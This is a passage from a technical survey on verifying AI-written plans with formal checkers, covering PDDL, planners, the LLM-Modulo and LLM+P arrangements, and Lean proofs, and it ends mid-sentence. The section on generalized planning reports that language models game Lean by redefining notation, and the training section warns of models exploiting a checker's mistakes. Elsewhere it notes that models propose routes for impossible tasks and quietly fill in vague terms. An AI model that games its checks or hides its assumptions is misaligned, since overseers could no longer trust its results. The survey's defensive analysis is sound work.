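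Deciding whether any plan exists is much harder. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that this problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

*Computational Complexity of Planning* (Helmert and Röger, 2025) explains both halves of the proof. Planning needs little memory because a program can guess one action at a time and keep only the current state and the remaining budget. Planning is as hard as any other problem in PSPACE because true-or-false facts can represent a computer's memory and actions its steps, so that the goal is reachable exactly when the computation ends with "yes". A fast method for all planning problems would therefore give one for every problem in PSPACE, and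 most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

With three pylons and the charge in whole units, the drone has 4 places, 8 combinations of inspected pylons and 101 levels of charge. That makes 3,232 possible states, which a computer can search in an instant. With 30 pylons there are more than three trillion. Planners use shortcuts that often find a plan without visiting most of the states, but they aren't guaranteed to finish in time. Checking a plan takes far less work, since a plan that visits each of the 30 pylons once and returns has only 61 steps.

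The computation needed to check a plan depends on the length of the plan as well as the length of the problem description, and some problems with short descriptions can only be solved by very long plans. For example, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Length is seldom a concern for a plan that a language model has written out in full.

The harder question, whether a task has no valid plan at all, does come up in practice. Under the landing version of the reserve rule, visiting all three pylons uses at least 75 units for flights and 15 for inspections, so the drone can never land with more than 10, which is below the required reserve. The checker would correctly reject every route a language model proposed, but no number of rejections proves that the task is impossible, because a proof has to cover all possible plans. *Formally Verified Certification of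 Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) points out that a plan is its own certificate, whereas a certificate that no plan exists can be exponentially long in the worst case.

The gap between checking and finding widens in richer languages:

| Planning problem | Checking a given plan | Deciding whether any plan exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, with every action listed separately | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
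| Basic, with variables in the actions | Polynomial time | EXPSPACE-complete (memory may grow exponentially) |
| Actions with several possible outcomes, all observable | Polynomial in the size of the written-out tree | EXP-complete (time grows exponentially) |
| Unbounded numbers | Polynomial time if actions add or subtract fixed amounts | Undecidable in most versions |

Numbers make planning undecidable because they can act as a computer's memory. Two counters that can grow without limit are enough to simulate any computer program, if true-or-false facts record which line of the program comes next. A planner that could always determine whether a plan exists could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

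*Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2025) proves that a program can always determine whether a plan exists when a problem has exactly two numeric variables and no true-or-false facts. Gnad and colleagues had earlier shown that adding a single true-or-false fact makes the question undecidable. Both results apply to actions that only add or subtract fixed amounts.

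Undecidability is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a systematic search will eventually find a plan if one exists. If none exists, the search may never stop. This problem doesn't arise for the drone because its charge stays between 0 and 100. Even with unbounded numbers, a checker can test a given plan by doing the arithmetic step by step.

Hierarchical plans are an exception to the rule that checking is easy. In hierarchical planning, a method breaks a large task such as "survey the line" into smaller tasks, and a plan is valid only if it results from permitted breakdowns. Lin and colleagues show that checking such a plan is NP-complete even when every action is listed separately, because the checker has to work out which breakdown produced it. With variables in the tasks, the problem is at least PSPACE-hard. If every breakdown fully orders its steps, checking without variables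 takes polynomial time. The plan's author can also make checking easy by supplying the breakdown with the plan.

### Languages with time

PDDL 2.1 gives each action a duration, so actions can overlap. *Decidability and Complexity of Action-Based Temporal Planning over Dense Time* (Gigante, Micheli and colleagues, 2020) shows that planning with durations remains PSPACE-complete, the same as without time, if no action may overlap another run of itself. A single drone satisfies this condition because it cannot start the flight from P1 to P2 while it is already making that flight.

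The proof translates planning problems into timed automata. A timed automaton is a diagram of locations and transitions with a set of clocks that all run at the same speed. A transition can require certain clock values and reset clocks, and a location can limit how long the automaton may stay there. For the drone, a clock might start at take-off, and the arrival transition might be possible after four minutes and compulsory by six. A checker then considers every arrival time in between.

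Gigante and colleagues' translation stores the facts in clocks, because giving each combination of facts its own location would double the number of locations with every new fact. All clocks advance together, so the difference between two of them stays the same as time passes. A difference of 0 can record that a fact is false, and a difference of 1 that it is true. The automaton therefore stays small, and deciding whether it can reach a given location is PSPACE-complete.

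Wang and Abdulaziz note that standard timed automata do not support continuous change or durations that depend on the state, both of which PDDL can describe. A drone that flies more slowly as its battery drains would therefore need a simplified model. Timed automata can use whole-number variables, but each needs a minimum and maximum value.

Software can sometimes find these values. In one of Wang and Abdulaziz's examples, a worker repairs fuses in a dark cellar by the light of matches. The count of lit matches has no stated maximum, but the worker can light each match only once, so the count can't exceed the number of matches supplied.

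### Temporal logic, behaviour trees and proofs

With □ for "always" and ○ for "in the next state", temporal logic can state both readings of the reserve rule:

- □(base → charge ≥ 20): whenever the drone is at base, it has at least 20 units.
- □((¬base ∧ ○base) → charge ≥ 20): whenever the drone is elsewhere and will be at base in the next state, it has at least 20 units.

A plan that ends produces a finite trace, a list of states from start to finish. The checker evaluates each part of the formula in each state, working backwards from the last one. The drone's plan has eight states and the landing formula has four parts, so the checker needs 32 small evaluations to decide whether the plan satisfies the formula.

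Finite traces need a convention for what "next" means in the last state. Suppose a rule requires the drone to upload a photograph in the state after each inspection, and the plan ends with an inspection. Logics for finite traces offer a strong version of "next", which is false when there is no next state, and a weak version, which is true. An engineer who picks the weak version would accept a plan that never uploads the last photograph.

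Signal temporal logic applies the same idea to quantities that change continuously. The formula □[0,1500](charge ≥ 20) requires at least 20 units of charge throughout the first 1,500 seconds. Many tools also report by how much a run satisfies or breaks the rule. If the drone lands within that time with 10 units, the result is −10, which shows the operator how far the charge fell below the limit. Real measurements are taken at intervals, however, so checking the rule requires an assumption about what happened between them.

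Behaviour trees are common in robotics and games. The software runs through the tree many times a second. A sequence node runs its branches in order until one fails, and a fallback node tries them in order until one succeeds. Engineers find the diagrams easy to read, but the same diagram can behave differently in different libraries. Suppose a sequence contains "charge above 40?" followed by "fly to P2". Some sequence nodes repeat the battery test throughout the flight, while others run it only once, before take-off. Engineers have to choose one of these meanings before they can check the plan formally, for example by translating the tree into states with guarded transitions.

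Dafny and Lean can express all the rules above. Dafny is a programming language in which the programmer writes conditions that must hold before and after each piece of code. Dafny turns these conditions into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver. If the solver stops without an answer, the program may still be correct, and the programmer has to add hints. In Lean, a person or a language model supplies the proof, and a small core program checks every step.

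The main advantage of these languages is that one proof can cover many missions. *Proof-Carrying Plans* and most other work on plan checking deal with one plan at a time. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) instead deals with general solutions, which are meant to work for every problem in a domain. Software converts PDDL problems to Lean and generates lemmas (small helper theorems) about what the actions change and leave unchanged. The language model can use these lemmas in its proofs. A human reviewer does not need to read the proofs but still has to read the definitions and the theorem statement, and few pilots or physicians can read Lean.

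The least expressive language that can state every rule seems best for most projects. PDDL with numbers is enough for a single drone mission, plus a temporal formula if a rule concerns more than the last state. Lean becomes attractive when an operator wants one guarantee for a family of missions.

### How a standard language can still be ambiguous

A published standard does not guarantee that every plan has one meaning. PDDL lets a modeller sort objects into types and declare that one type belongs under another. Its grammar also allows a supertype with "either", as in this line for the drone:

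```
(:types mast - (either pylon antenna))
```

This could mean that every mast counts as both a pylon and an antenna, or that each mast is one or the other and the file does not specify which. Suppose the action "inspect" accepts only pylons and the plan inspects mast M1. Under the first reading, the plan is valid. Under the second, M1 might be an antenna, so a careful checker rejects the same plan with the same files.

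Abdulaziz and Lammich (2020) ran into this problem when they defined the core of PDDL in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which accepts no vague definitions. They found that the meaning of "either" supertypes was unclear and that existing checkers seemed to interpret them differently, so they left the feature out. "Either" can also appear in the type of an object or of an action's parameter, and there they chose one reading: an object fits a parameter if each of the object's possible types falls under at least one type that the parameter allows. An object declared as either a pylon or an antenna therefore cannot be used where a pylon is required. Their formalization, *AI Planning Languages Semantics*, gives an exact meaning to a somewhat smaller language than the standard describes.

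PDDL 2.1 has a similar problem with timing. Events that interfere with each other must not happen at the same moment. Gigante and colleagues point out that the formal definition accepts any gap between them, however small, but a later part of the PDDL 2.1 document introduces a minimum gap, ε, to make checking easier. If the drone reaches P2 at 300 seconds and starts the inspection at 300.0005, the plan is valid under the formal definition but invalid when ε is a thousandth of a second.

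The choice greatly affects how hard planning is. If an action may overlap another run of itself, deciding whether a plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete with a fixed ε and undecidable if any gap is enough. The choice matters less for checking. VAL, the standard PDDL checker, takes ε as an input and rejects otherwise valid plans if the user sets it too high. Abdulaziz and Koller's checker uses exact fractions and needs no ε. The two checkers gave the same result on every plan in Abdulaziz and Koller's tests, so the ambiguity probably matters little for ordinary plans. But a team that relies on a guarantee should know which definition its checker uses, and can avoid the issue by leaving clear gaps between events.

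### What happened when medicine built formal languages

Researchers have tried formal plan languages on real clinical guidelines, which are plans for treating patients. They have designed several languages for these guidelines since the 1990s. Ten Teije and colleagues considered many of these languages too informal to verify, partly because they included free text, but named Asbru and PROforma as exceptions. A PROforma guideline consists of decisions, actions, requests for data, and plans that contain other tasks.

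Asbru represents a guideline as a hierarchy of plans. Each plan can have intentions, which state what it should achieve or avoid, and conditions for starting, aborting and finishing. In the jaundice protocol, for example, doctors abort intensive light therapy if the baby's level of bilirubin, the substance that causes jaundice, has not fallen after four hours. Asbru can also express uncertain timing by giving ranges for a plan's start, finish and duration.

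In a European project called Protocure, ten Teije and colleagues translated two protocols into Asbru. One was the jaundice protocol of the American Academy of Pediatrics, and the other was a Dutch protocol for type 2 diabetes that general practitioners used every day. Both had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The translation revealed 61 problems:

| Protocol | Ambiguity | Incompleteness | Inconsistency | Redundancy |
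| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jaundice | 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 4 | 38 | 0 | 2 |

Most of the problems were gaps. The jaundice protocol told doctors to consider a "rapid" rise in bilirubin without defining "rapid". It was also inconsistent, for example about which babies it covered. The title limited it to healthy newborns, and the text stated that babies with visible jaundice in their first 24 hours do not count as healthy, but the protocol also gave instructions for those babies. A panel of medical experts judged that the problems the project had found were serious.

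The team then translated the jaundice protocol from Asbru into the language of KIV, a proof assistant, and proved some of its properties, including that bilirubin falls by at least 1 mg/dl within four to six hours while intensive light therapy continues. KIV found this proof automatically, in more than a thousand steps, after earlier attempts had exposed errors. The property appears to hold largely because the plan stops when the level doesn't fall, so the proof is about the protocol's logic, not whether the treatment works.

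Most of the practical benefit came before any proof, when people had to give every phrase an exact meaning and so found the 61 problems. The KIV translation exposed unclear points in Asbru itself, but ten Teije and colleagues write that they cannot strictly credit it with improving the original protocol.

Asbru nevertheless remained mainly a research tool. For example, *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance* later used it to assess whether diabetes care followed a guideline. *A formal statechart model of immediate neonatal adaptation guidelines* says that formal models are notably sparse in its field, the care of babies just after birth. It names the flowchart as the main tool for models that people are meant to read.

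The likely reasons are practical. The translation took considerable effort. The ten pages of the jaundice protocol became about 40 plans, which filled 18 pages in a simplified notation and 30 in the full one. Guidelines also change. The American collection that included the protocol accepted only guidelines written or reviewed within the last five years, so a formal version would need regular updates. Some vagueness is also deliberate, because it leaves room for differences between hospitals and doctors.

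Language models could remove much of the work of translation, but they could also remove its main benefit. A researcher who finds "rapid" without a definition has to ask a doctor what it means, whereas a language model can choose a number and produce a file that looks complete. Anyone who uses a model should require it to list every such choice, so that a doctor can confirm or correct the number before a checker uses it.

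## Dividing the work between the language model and the planner

A checker's result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the plan, so a team can divide the earlier work as it likes. A language model can write the whole plan, or it can write only the formal problem and leave the search to a classical planner, a program that looks for plans when the starting state is known and actions have predictable effects. The model can also write a program that produces plans for every task of a given type. A checker can check the finished plan or remove invalid steps while the model is still writing. These choices affect how often the team gets a usable plan, what the plan costs, and which mistakes can go undetected.

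### How well language models plan

For several years, many researchers held that language models could not plan. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. One of the tests was Blocksworld, in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Claude 3 Opus solved 59% of 600 Blocksworld tasks, but none once the actions and objects had misleading names, a change that does not affect a classical planner. Kambhampati and colleagues took this drop as a sign that the models were mostly recalling similar plans, not working out new ones.

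In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) compared language models with classical planners on 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Each language model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, and had no tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task. The researchers checked every plan from a language model with VAL, the standard PDDL checker. They then repeated the test with random strings in place of all names.

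| Planner or model | Tasks solved (of 360) | Solved with scrambled names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These tasks were much harder than the older ones. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, while those in a common earlier benchmark have at most five. GPT-5 found a valid 1,729-step plan for a problem about lifts.

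The totals combine domains with very different results. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best where a plan repeats the same pattern. For example, it solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children, while the best classical planner solved 31. On tasks about planetary rovers, it solved 16 and LAMA solved 34.

Memory doesn't seem to explain the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the scrambled names, so it may have drawn on similar tasks in its training data. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total when the names were scrambled.

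Language models need far more computing power than classical planners to do this. The classical planners ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically needed seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors, and Corrêa and colleagues put the difference in energy at several orders of magnitude. Their tasks also accept any valid plan, so they don't test how well language models find the shortest plan. Nor do they test planning with durations and numbers, which the invented drone would need. OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, which appears below, so current models would probably score higher.

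### Why the ability to plan does not replace a check

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and it took a checker to identify them. Corrêa and colleagues point out that a language model is neither sound nor complete as a planner. A sound planner returns only valid plans, and a complete one finds a plan whenever one exists. A higher success rate helps, but it gives little information about any single plan. The fleet of 500 drones imagined earlier produces 24,000 plans in a shift. If 99.9% of them were valid, 24 would still be invalid and would read just like the valid ones.

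Planning well is also a different skill from noticing that a task is impossible. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave language models 50 tasks described in prose and checked every action against a PDDL model that they could not see. Ten of the tasks had no solution. In one, the researchers had removed the only truck from the city where a package had to arrive. The language models recognised an impossible task in only 32 of 360 attempts, and 13 of those successes came from a single task. They called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts.

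The researchers chose older models that do not reason at length before answering, such as GPT-4o, so current models may do much better. The test still matters for safety because people under pressure ask for impossible things. For example, they might ask for a route that inspects all three pylons with a landing reserve of 20. No route can do both, so a model that always offers a route will offer one that breaks the rule.

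### The language model writes the plan and a checker tests it

The simplest arrangement is a loop like SafePilot's. Kambhampati and colleagues call their version LLM-Modulo, and it works as follows:

1. The language model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. A set of critics examines the plan. Hard critics test correctness, for example by running VAL on a PDDL plan. Soft critics judge matters such as style or the user's preferences, and they can be language models themselves.
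3. If every hard critic accepts the plan, it can go to the user or the machine.
4. Otherwise a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

The criticism can be a bare rejection, a list of errors or a suggested repair. Experts help build the domain model once per domain, and users fill gaps in the problem description once per problem, but people take no part in the rounds of criticism.

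Every plan that leaves the loop has passed the hard critics, so if the critics are sound, the plan is valid under the domain model. The loop typically fails by producing no plan, because the language model may never propose a valid one. With VAL as the critic, language models solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of problems in Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. They solved only about 10% of Blocksworld problems when the names were misleading.

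Extra rounds help less than they would if each attempt were independent. With an independent 30% chance of passing on each attempt, 15 attempts would produce a valid plan 99.5% of the time. The lower figures suggest that the model cannot solve some tasks even when it gets a list of its errors.

The loop also makes a flaw in the check more dangerous. Suppose the specification omits a rule, so that 2% of unsafe plans pass. If 90% of the model's proposals are unsafe, then out of 1,000 proposals the checker accepts 100 safe plans and 18 unsafe ones, so 15% of accepted plans are unsafe. If only 10% of the proposals are unsafe, that share falls to about 0.2%. Designers can rarely be sure that a specification is complete, so the quality of the language model still matters to safety.

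A language model acting as its own hard critic cannot guarantee that a plan is correct. Kambhampati and colleagues found that GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions to a graph-colouring puzzle than at producing them. Its results got worse when it criticised its own answers, because it failed to recognise correct ones. This finding is also dated, since GPT-5 judged 99.6% of plans correctly in the J.P. Morgan experiment described earlier. But that is still only a measured success rate, so the model's verdict needs checking for the same reasons the plan does.

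### The language model writes the problem and a planner solves it

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) leaves the search to a classical planner. An expert first writes the PDDL domain file, and someone supplies one example problem in both prose and PDDL. The language model then turns the user's request into a problem file, which lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. The planner, Fast Downward, searches for a plan, and the language model translates the result into prose.

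The method needed the worked example. Without it, GPT-4 wrote a Blocksworld file that used an invented term, "empty", and left out the fact that one block was on the table. Liu and colleagues tested the method on 20 tasks in each of seven domains, and it solved none of them without an example. With an example, it solved 90% of the Blocksworld tasks, compared with 30% for GPT-4 alone, and every task in a domain about a robot bartender, where GPT-4 alone solved none. Neither approach solved any tasks in a domain about painting floor tiles.

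A newer version catches some of the language model's errors as they occur. In *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, Saraiva and Kirste had the model build the problem through small commands, such as declaring an object or adding a goal. A planning library stores the problem and rejects any command that doesn't fit the domain, for example one that gives two arguments to a fact that takes one. The model can correct a single entry without rewriting the file, and it must review the whole problem before the planner starts. On 2,550 problems in three domains, two open-weight models obtained valid plans 99–100% of the time. Ordinary requests would probably be harder, because the researchers supplied the domain files and most of the prose descriptions followed fixed templates.

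The guarantee here is stronger than the loop's. Most classical planners are sound and complete, so with enough time they find a plan if one exists, and many can show when none exists. For the drone with a landing reserve, a complete planner could report that the task is impossible.

The typical failure is a correct plan for the wrong problem. Suppose the operator asks for all three pylons and the language model leaves P3 out of the goal. The planner finds the route base, P1, P2, base, which ends with 35 units left. A checker that reads the same problem file accepts this plan, even though the task the operator asked for is impossible. A second check against that file would also miss the omission, so a person or a separate tool has to compare the file with the original request. Translating the plan back into prose can also introduce errors, so a machine should execute the planner's own output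 instead of the prose version.

The risk grows if the language model also writes the action rules, because one wrong fact in them can block every plan. *Planning in the Dark* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2025) cites an earlier project in which an expert needed 59 rounds of corrections to repair one domain. Its own method instead has several copies of a language model write each action, then discards versions whose meaning seems far from the description and runs the planner on combinations of the rest. Ten versions of each of five actions would give 100,000 combinations before filtering, so at least one is likely to yield a plan.

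That solves the problem of finding a plan, but a solvable set of rules may still be wrong, as in the earlier ring-sorting task. Huang and colleagues' software therefore ranks the candidates by similarity of meaning and can show them to an expert, who makes the final choice. This seems a sensible use of an expert's time, but the similarity score should not determine the choice for a safety-critical plan.

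### A checker removes invalid steps while the model writes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. In *Enhancing GPT-based Planning Policies by Model-based Plan Validation*, Rossetti, Tummolo and colleagues add a checker to this process for PlanGPT, a small model trained from scratch on planning problems. Their software keeps the ten most probable partial plans. Whenever the latest tokens complete an action, the checker tests whether the action's precondition holds. If it doesn't, the software sets the action's probability to zero and drops that partial plan.

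In their example, a yellow block sits on a red one. The model gives a probability of 0.4 to picking up the red block and 0.3 to picking up the yellow one. Without the checker, the software would choose the red block and the whole plan would be invalid. The checker makes it choose the yellow block instead and continue.

The change improved results in all eight domains, each with more than 6,000 test problems. In Logistics, the share of solved problems rose from 63.7% to 79.5%. The change added four to five seconds to the roughly ten seconds it took to write a plan.

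Every action in the resulting plans is allowed at the point where it occurs, but the plan may never reach its goal. In Logistics the number of such plans rose from 1,126 to 1,360, because some plans that would have broken a precondition now failed to reach the goal instead. The software can also run out of candidates if all ten are invalid or have reached a state that allows no further action. A team therefore still has to check the finished plan against the goal and the safety rules. It also needs control over how the model chooses tokens, which companies that rent access to a model often lack.

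Agents that act one step at a time could use a similar filter. In Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o solved 31 of 40 solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan, but only 16 when it chose and carried out one action at a time. Acting step by step is in principle no harder, because an agent can write the whole plan first and then carry it out. Looking up the current state would have helped, but the agents did so before only 7.3% of their actions. An invalid action ended about two thirds of their attempts, and adding a second copy of the model as a critic barely changed that share. The researchers recommend that a sound checker intercept invalid actions, but they leave open whether the agents would then recover.

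Such a filter is not enough for a machine that is already moving. Suppose the drone must land with at least 20 units and a filter blocks any action that breaks this rule. The filter allows the flights to P1, P2 and P3, and the drone arrives at P3 with 40 units. The direct flight home needs 25, which would leave only 15, so the filter blocks it. A detour through P2 uses even more. The drone is stranded even though the filter allowed every flight it made. Checking the complete plan before take-off avoids this.

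### The language model writes a program that solves every task

The arrangements so far use a language model for each new task. The model can instead write a general plan once. A general plan is a program, with loops and conditions, that takes any task in a domain and returns a plan for it, so planning a new task only requires running the program.

In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) had language models write such programs in Python. The model first describes a strategy in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. It then follows the outline on a few sample tasks, and VAL finds the errors in the resulting plans. Correcting the strategy at this stage keeps the model from turning a flawed strategy into code. The best configuration solved 82% of test tasks on average over 17 domains. *GenePlan* (Murray,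 Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) evolved programs through repeated variation and selection to make the plans shorter. With GPT-4o this cost an average of $1.82 per domain, and the programs took about half a second per task. Their plans scored 0.91 for quality, close to the 0.93 of leading classical planners.

A program that solves every test task may still fail on others, so Stein and colleagues examined their best programs by hand. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) proposes another way to limit this risk, which is to use the program only to guide a planner's search. The search remains sound, so a bad program can slow it but cannot make the planner return an invalid plan.

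#### Proving that the program always works

In September 2026, Katharina Stein, Chaahat Jain, Jörg Hoffmann and Alexander Koller replaced the examination by hand with a machine-checked proof in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*. One of their examples is a domain called Spanner, in which a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, where he has to tighten loose nuts. Spanners lie along the path, and each works only once. The general plan is to pick up every spanner on the way and use a different one for each nut.

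A converter first turns the PDDL domain into Lean, following fixed rules and using no language model. It numbers the objects, represents facts such as "this nut is tight" as functions that return true or false, and gives each action one function for its precondition and another for its effect. The researchers argue that a plan is valid in Lean exactly when the corresponding plan is valid in PDDL. Their argument is on paper, so the converter, an ordinary Python program, is part of the trusted base.

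GPT-5.6-Sol then writes the general plan as a Lean function called solve, which takes a starting state s and a goal g and returns a list of actions. The software runs it on six sample tasks and checks the results with VAL. If they pass, the language model has to prove a theorem, which in simplified notation reads:

> For every s and g that satisfy the domain constraints, every action in solve(s, g) is allowed when its turn comes, and the final state satisfies g.

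The theorem covers tasks with any number of nuts and any length of path. Once Lean accepts the proof, nobody has to check each plan separately, as long as the task satisfies the constraints and the program runs as written.

People still supply several inputs:

- **The PDDL domain.** If an action has the wrong effect, the theorem is about the wrong actions.
- **The domain constraints.** For Spanner, these require at least as many spanners as nuts, a path without loops, and nuts that are all loose at the start.
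- **Invariants**, which are facts that stay true in every reachable state, such as "each nut is either loose or tight". They follow from the constraints and the actions, but stating them saves the language model work. It has to prove that each action preserves them.
- **A strategy.** The researchers began with the pseudocode from the 2025 work, and they checked and sometimes revised it.

The constraints need the most care. If they allow a task with three nuts and two spanners, the theorem is false and no proof exists, so the mistake shows up when the proof fails. If they are too strict, the proof may succeed but not cover tasks the user needs. If they contradict each other, no task satisfies them and the theorem is trivially true. A simple precaution is to test the constraints on real tasks from the intended use.

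The team also had to guard against cheating, because language models sometimes make Lean accept code that does not prove the intended result. For example, a model can redefine the notation so that the theorem looks the same but is easier to prove. The software rejects custom notation, compares the theorem with the required text, and allows only Lean's standard axioms. Finally, it rebuilds everything from scratch and runs Lean's separate checker.

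#### Results in thirteen domains

GPT-5.6-Sol wrote a program that solved the six sample tasks in all 13 domains. For seven domains it also produced a complete proof within a few attempts. For the other six it returned a message that the proof was too complex to write in one go. The researchers then asked for a sketch made up of smaller lemmas, which the software checked and repaired one at a time. This worked in five of the six. The whole process took 9 to 54 minutes per domain.

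The exception was Transport, a delivery domain. The program solved every task in the easy and medium test sets of the 2023 planning competition, but the language model could not complete a proof that Lean accepted. The program may well be correct, but the tests don't rule out a failure on some rare arrangement of roads and packages. A team could still use the program by running each plan it produces through an ordinary checker, though the team might occasionally be left without a valid plan.

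Twelve out of 13 is a major advance, since earlier automatic proofs covered only simple domains or restricted cases. However, the researchers selected the 13 domains by leaving out four of the 17 from the 2025 work. One closely resembled another domain, two had solvability conditions that were hard to state, and language models struggle to find a general plan for the fourth. The converter also handles only a basic part of PDDL, without costs, durations or numbers. The drone's charge would again have to be expressed as true-or-false facts, and the constraints would have to ensure that the battery is large enough for the line.

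### Training a language model on a checker's feedback

A checker can also help earlier, while a language model is learning to plan. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 1.7-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems from ten domains, each with a correct plan to imitate. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from the same domains, but for none of the 500 problems from two domains it had not trained on.

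They then replaced most of the imitation with rewards from VAL. After one pass through the training data, the model began writing several plans for each problem. A valid plan earned 1 point, a plan that ran but missed the goal earned 0.1, and a plan that broke a precondition lost 0.1. The model reached about 80% in half as many passes as imitation needed, although each pass took roughly five times as long. It still scored zero on the two unfamiliar domains. Most of its plans there used correct syntax and allowed actions, but the actions either repeated in a loop or led no closer to the goal.

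In this experiment, the benefit of the feedback did not carry over to unseen domains. One small model and two test domains are too few to show that it never does, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's results with scrambled names suggest that large models learn something more general. But a team that trains a small model to run on board a drone should test it on every new kind of mission. The team would also be wise to use a different checker for the final decision, because the model may learn to exploit the training checker's mistakes.

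### Which arrangement suits which situation

If a team has a reliable domain file and a planner that supports the file's language, the best default seems to be to have the language model write only the problem file. The planner's search takes little compute and can reveal that a task is impossible, and the problem file is short enough for a person to review. Kambhampati and colleagues, who favour the loop, accept that a classical planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient where it applies.

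When the planner runs out of time, the team can ask a language model for a plan. Plans from either source go through the same final check against the same problem file. The sandwich and rover tasks show that the planner and the language model have different strengths.

The loop is better when no single planner's language can express all the requirements. A plan for a space mission, for instance, may have to pass a timing checker, a power simulator and reviews by several human specialists. Each can check only part of the plan, so the result is only as strong as the weakest check.

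Removing invalid steps while the model writes the plan suits a team that runs its own small model and needs an answer within seconds. A general program with a proof is more attractive for a fleet that flies the same kind of mission thousands of times, because the language model finishes its work before the first take-off and the effort of writing the constraints is spread over all the flights. Checking the single plan takes far less work for a mission that happens once.

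## Turning written requirements into formal ones that mean the same

A checker compares the plan with a formal specification, which someone has to translate from a requirement in ordinary language. The translation is faithful if it means what the person who wrote the requirement meant. No program can prove this, because a proof connects one formal statement to another, and an English sentence has no formal meaning. Someone could first write the sentence's meaning as a formula, but that formula would also be a translation and would need the same proof.

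*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) illustrates this with a rule from computer security: "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." "Authenticated" could mean that each request carries some valid credential, that both computers present certificates, or that they present certificates and the request also carries a signed token. The paper leaves the rule in English because any formula would already express just one of these meanings. Evidence that a translation is faithful therefore has to come from tests, comparisons and human judgement.

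### Two readings of the reserve rule

Suppose the drone's operator builds a landing pad at P3, where a crew can collect the drone. The language model proposes a shorter plan: inspect P1, P2 and P3 in turn and land on the pad. The rule is still "keep a reserve of 20". The readings discussed earlier, about landing at base and turning for home, do not restrict this flight because the drone never returns. Two other readings do:

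- Reading A: the charge never falls below 20.
- Reading B: at any moment, the drone could fly to base and land there with at least 20.

In temporal logic, A is □(charge ≥ 20) and B is □(charge − home ≥ 20). Here "home" is the least charge needed to fly to base, which is 0 at base, 20 from P1 or P2, and 25 from P3.

| After this step | Charge | Charge left if the drone flew home now |
| --- | --- | --- |
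| Start at base | 100 | 100 |
| Fly to P1 | 80 | 60 |
| Inspect P1 | 75 | 55 |
| Fly to P2 | 60 | 40 |
| Inspect P2 | 55 | 35 |
| Fly to P3 | 40 | 15 |
| Inspect P3 and land | 35 | 10 |

The plan passes under A, since the charge never drops below 35. It fails under B as soon as the drone reaches P3, and a flight home after the inspection would leave only 10. The right verdict depends on why the operator wants a reserve. A is enough to protect the battery from running too low. If the reserve is for emergencies, such as a vehicle blocking the pad, the operator needs B.

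B is stricter than A: any plan that satisfies B also satisfies A, because flying home never adds charge. The two rules always agree on flights that end at base without recharging. If such a flight satisfies A, the drone lands with a charge of at least 20. From any earlier point, the route home that uses the least charge would have used no more than the rest of the actual flight did, so it would also have left at least 20. A team that tests its formal rule only on these flights therefore can't tell which of the two rules it has written.

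### Valid syntax, solvable problems and faithful translations

A PDDL file can pass two automatic tests and still be unfaithful. A parser tests whether the file follows PDDL's syntax, and a planner then tests whether the problem has a solution. If the drone's problem file omits the drone's starting position, it can still parse correctly, but the planner finds no plan because no action is allowed. If the file leaves P3 out of the goal, as in the earlier example, it passes both tests but describes the wrong mission.

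A file that matches the written requirements can also be unsolvable. For example, the three-pylon mission with a landing reserve of 20 is impossible, so any file for it that a planner can solve must contain a mistake.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether PDDL problem files written by language models parse, can be solved, and describe the right planning problem. Its benchmark has 145,918 pairs, each with a prose description of a problem and a reference PDDL file. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote problem files without any training on the benchmark. Of its files, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% described the right problem, so about 70% were solvable but wrong.

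Comparing a generated file with a reference file is harder than it sounds, because many different files can describe the same problem. Zuo and colleagues' program does it in three steps:

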